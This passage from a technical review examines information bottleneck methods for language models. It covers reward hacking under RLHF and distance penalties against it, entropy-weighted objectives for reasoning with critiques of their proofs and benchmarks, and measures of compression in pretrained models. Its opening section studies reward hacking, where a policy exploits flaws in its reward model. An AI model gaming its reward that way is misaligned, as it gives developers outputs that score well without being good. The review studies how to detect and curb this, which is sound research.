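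The 2024 paper measures the drift by clustering the new responses and adding up each cluster's distance from the nearest old response, weighted by the cluster's size. In one run with a standard reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. The 2025 paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each shift by how much the old responses vary in that direction, so a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 where their standard deviation is 0.1. It measures severity as the share of new responses that are farther away than 99% of the old ones would be under a Gaussian distribution.

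The distance can also serve as a penalty. The language model then maximises its reward minus γ times the distance, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The table compares InfoRM, with and without this penalty, against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Each cell gives InfoRM's percentages of wins and losses as judged by GPT-4, leaving out ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts, InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with distance penalty |
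|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

On harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck alone did not stop reward hacking. For two of the four language models, it lost more often than it won. Adding a distance penalty fixed this, and adding a KL penalty largely did too. InfoRM with the distance penalty led InfoRM with the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness prompts, but by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness prompts. The larger lead supports the claim that the distance penalty leaves the language model more room to improve.

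Severity is weak evidence for the distance penalty, because training with the penalty directly reduces the distance that severity measures. GPT-4's judgments don't depend on that distance, but GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, and it both judged the responses and identified the hacked ones. Because the distance can be large for good changes as well as harmful ones, the penalty could also discourage a response much better than anything the old model wrote.

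### Compressing a chain of reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning. The model receives a question q, writes out its reasoning r, and earns a reward if its final answer matches the correct answer a. Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, treat the reasoning as the code:

maximise I(r;a) − βI(q;r)

Good reasoning should point to the answer without depending on incidental details of the question. Lei and colleagues put the multiplier on the other term and set it to 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5 in this report's notation.

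To get a usable penalty, they write the two terms as H(r) − H(r|a) and H(r) − H(r|q). They assume that training leaves H(r) unchanged, and they replace H(r|a) with an upper bound, H(r|q,a) plus a constant. For a response with tokens oₜ, the problem becomes

minimise Σₜ [H(oₜ | earlier tokens, q, a) − βH(oₜ | earlier tokens, q)]

The second entropy, Hₜ for short, is the model's ordinary uncertainty about its next token. The first would require generating more text with the answer in view, and generation already takes more than half the training time. Lei and colleagues therefore use the token's advantage Aₜ, which reinforcement learning computes anyway, as a guide to how important the token is. The final method adds one term to the training objective:

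α Σₜ AₜHₜ

A token with a positive advantage earns a bonus for uncertainty, and one with a negative advantage pays a penalty for it.

The last steps do not follow from the bottleneck. The model reasons without access to the correct answer, so given the question, the answer provides no further information about the reasoning, and H(r|q,a) equals H(r|q). Lei and colleagues use this equality in a later proof. It turns the objective into (1 − β) Σₜ Hₜ, which penalises uncertainty equally at every token. The method treats tokens differently only because it replaces H(r|q,a) with the entropy of a model that can see the answer, and then replaces that entropy with the advantage.

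The later proof is for a generalisation bound adapted from Kawaguchi and colleagues. It replaces the information that the weights carry about the training set with the squared size of the change in the weights. This step treats the KL divergence between a single point and a Gaussian distribution as finite when it is infinite, so the proof does not establish the bound.

The penalty itself may still work. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics questions, using PPO and also DAPO, a method that gives every token in a response the same advantage. They tested it on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 30 from each of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem, averaged over the ten best checkpoints.

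| Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.8 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 30.5 |
| PPO, equal entropy bonus for all tokens | 62.3 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 28.7 |
| PPO, advantage-weighted entropy | 66.8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 33.2 |
| DAPO | 85.7 | 18.2 | 16.3 | 40.1 |
| DAPO, equal entropy bonus for all tokens | 82.3 | 19.7 | 11.1 | 37.7 |
| DAPO, advantage-weighted entropy | 84.3 | 24.6 | 16.3 | 41.7 |

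The weighted version improved the average by 2.7 points with PPO and 1.6 with DAPO, while the equal bonus lowered both. The DAPO gain comes entirely from the 2024 examination, where the 6.4-point gain is about two problems out of 30. Choosing the best checkpoints by their scores on the test problems raises every figure, and the table has no measure of variation between training runs. With DAPO, the term rewards uncertainty in correct responses and penalises it in wrong ones. Lei and colleagues suggest that this stabilises training by opposing the usual changes in certainty, since learning from correct responses tends to make the model more certain.

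*IIB-LPO* (2026) keeps this formulation's assumption about H(r) and derives a score for whole reasoning paths, which favours correct paths that are likely under the model. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) revises the formulation, arguing that the chain Y–X–Z does not hold for language models because they read both the question and their own reasoning when they write the answer. It therefore rewards I(Y;Z|X), the information about the answer that the reasoning adds to the question.

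How much information the reasoning adds about the answer depends on whose uncertainty is measured. A mathematics question already determines its correct answer, so the reasoning adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power. A real model cannot work out the answer at once, so the reasoning helps it get there. V-information, which assumes a limited decoder, and probabilities taken from the model itself both capture this benefit.

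### Are language models compressors?

Other researchers use the bottleneck to describe language models trained without a compression penalty. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) follows the open OLMo2 models through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The input X is the current token or the last few tokens, and the target Y is the same number of tokens that come next.

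Conklin and colleagues' estimator is a softened form of counting. It scales each internal representation to length 1, compares its direction with those of 100 random points, and divides the representation among the points according to how close they are. Averaging over many tokens gives a distribution over the 100 points, whose entropy is used as an estimate of H(Z). Repeating this for each value of X gives H(Z|X), which is subtracted from H(Z) to estimate I(X;Z). They computed these estimates on 10,000 passages of web text and averaged them over layers. They say the results are useful for comparing models on the same text, not as true values.

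In the 7-billion-parameter model, both information terms rose early in training, then I(X;Z) fell at about the time the prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, while the 1-billion one never compressed much. Size alone does not explain the difference, because in Pythia, an older family trained on far less text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while a 6.9-billion one was still gaining information at the end of training. The rise and later fall are the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed, but the estimator responds to geometric compression, so the fall may mean only that the representations became concentrated in fewer directions.

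The paper's claim that models approach optimal compression is weaker. Conklin and colleagues use the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) as the limit, and acknowledge that it is looser than the true bottleneck curve. The line is a limit only if the representation depends on X alone. If X is a single token, a language model's representation of it also depends on earlier tokens, which help predict the next one, so I(Z;Y) could exceed I(X;Z).

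Longer contexts bring a different problem, because when X and Y are each three or four tokens long, many of them occur only once in the sample. If all of them did, the estimator would treat every position as its own category for both variables. The two information terms would then be equal, and models would lie on the line whatever they had learned. Conklin and colleagues did find that models lie closer to the line with longer contexts. They consider their three-token estimates reliable and their four-token ones noisy.

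They also compared 47 finished models from six families. With single tokens, the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, but almost none with the one benchmark of following precise instructions. Average performance correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with the information that a model's representations carry about which of two responses people preferred. The ratio may be a convenient way to rank models without running the benchmarks, but the correlations do not show that compression improves performance, and models from one family share data and training methods.

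Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a different result on performance with a different measure. They took 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and grouped each model's representations of the words with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters. They then scored a grouping C by

I(X;C) + β × average squared distance from a word to the centre of its group

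Here a lower score is better and a larger β means less compression. The first term can be computed exactly by counting, without an estimator, because each word belongs to one group. With 34 equal groups, for example, this term would be log₂ 34 = 5.1 bits. The score has no target Y, so it is closer to rate distortion theory than to the bottleneck.

The groupings from more than 40 models agreed with the human categories far better than chance, but the models were poor at judging which members are typical, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groupings also scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compression while people keep richer distinctions.

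The scoring largely guarantees that result, because k-means chooses groups to make the squared distances small in the model's own representation, which the people who made the human categories had no access to. Even a model with no bias towards compression would probably score better than the human categories. The scores are also hard to compare between models, since multiplying every representation by two quadruples the distance term without changing the groups.

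Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their score and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found, because Shani's score measures how compactly a model arranges a list of nouns, while Conklin's measures how the model's representations relate to neighbouring tokens in running text.
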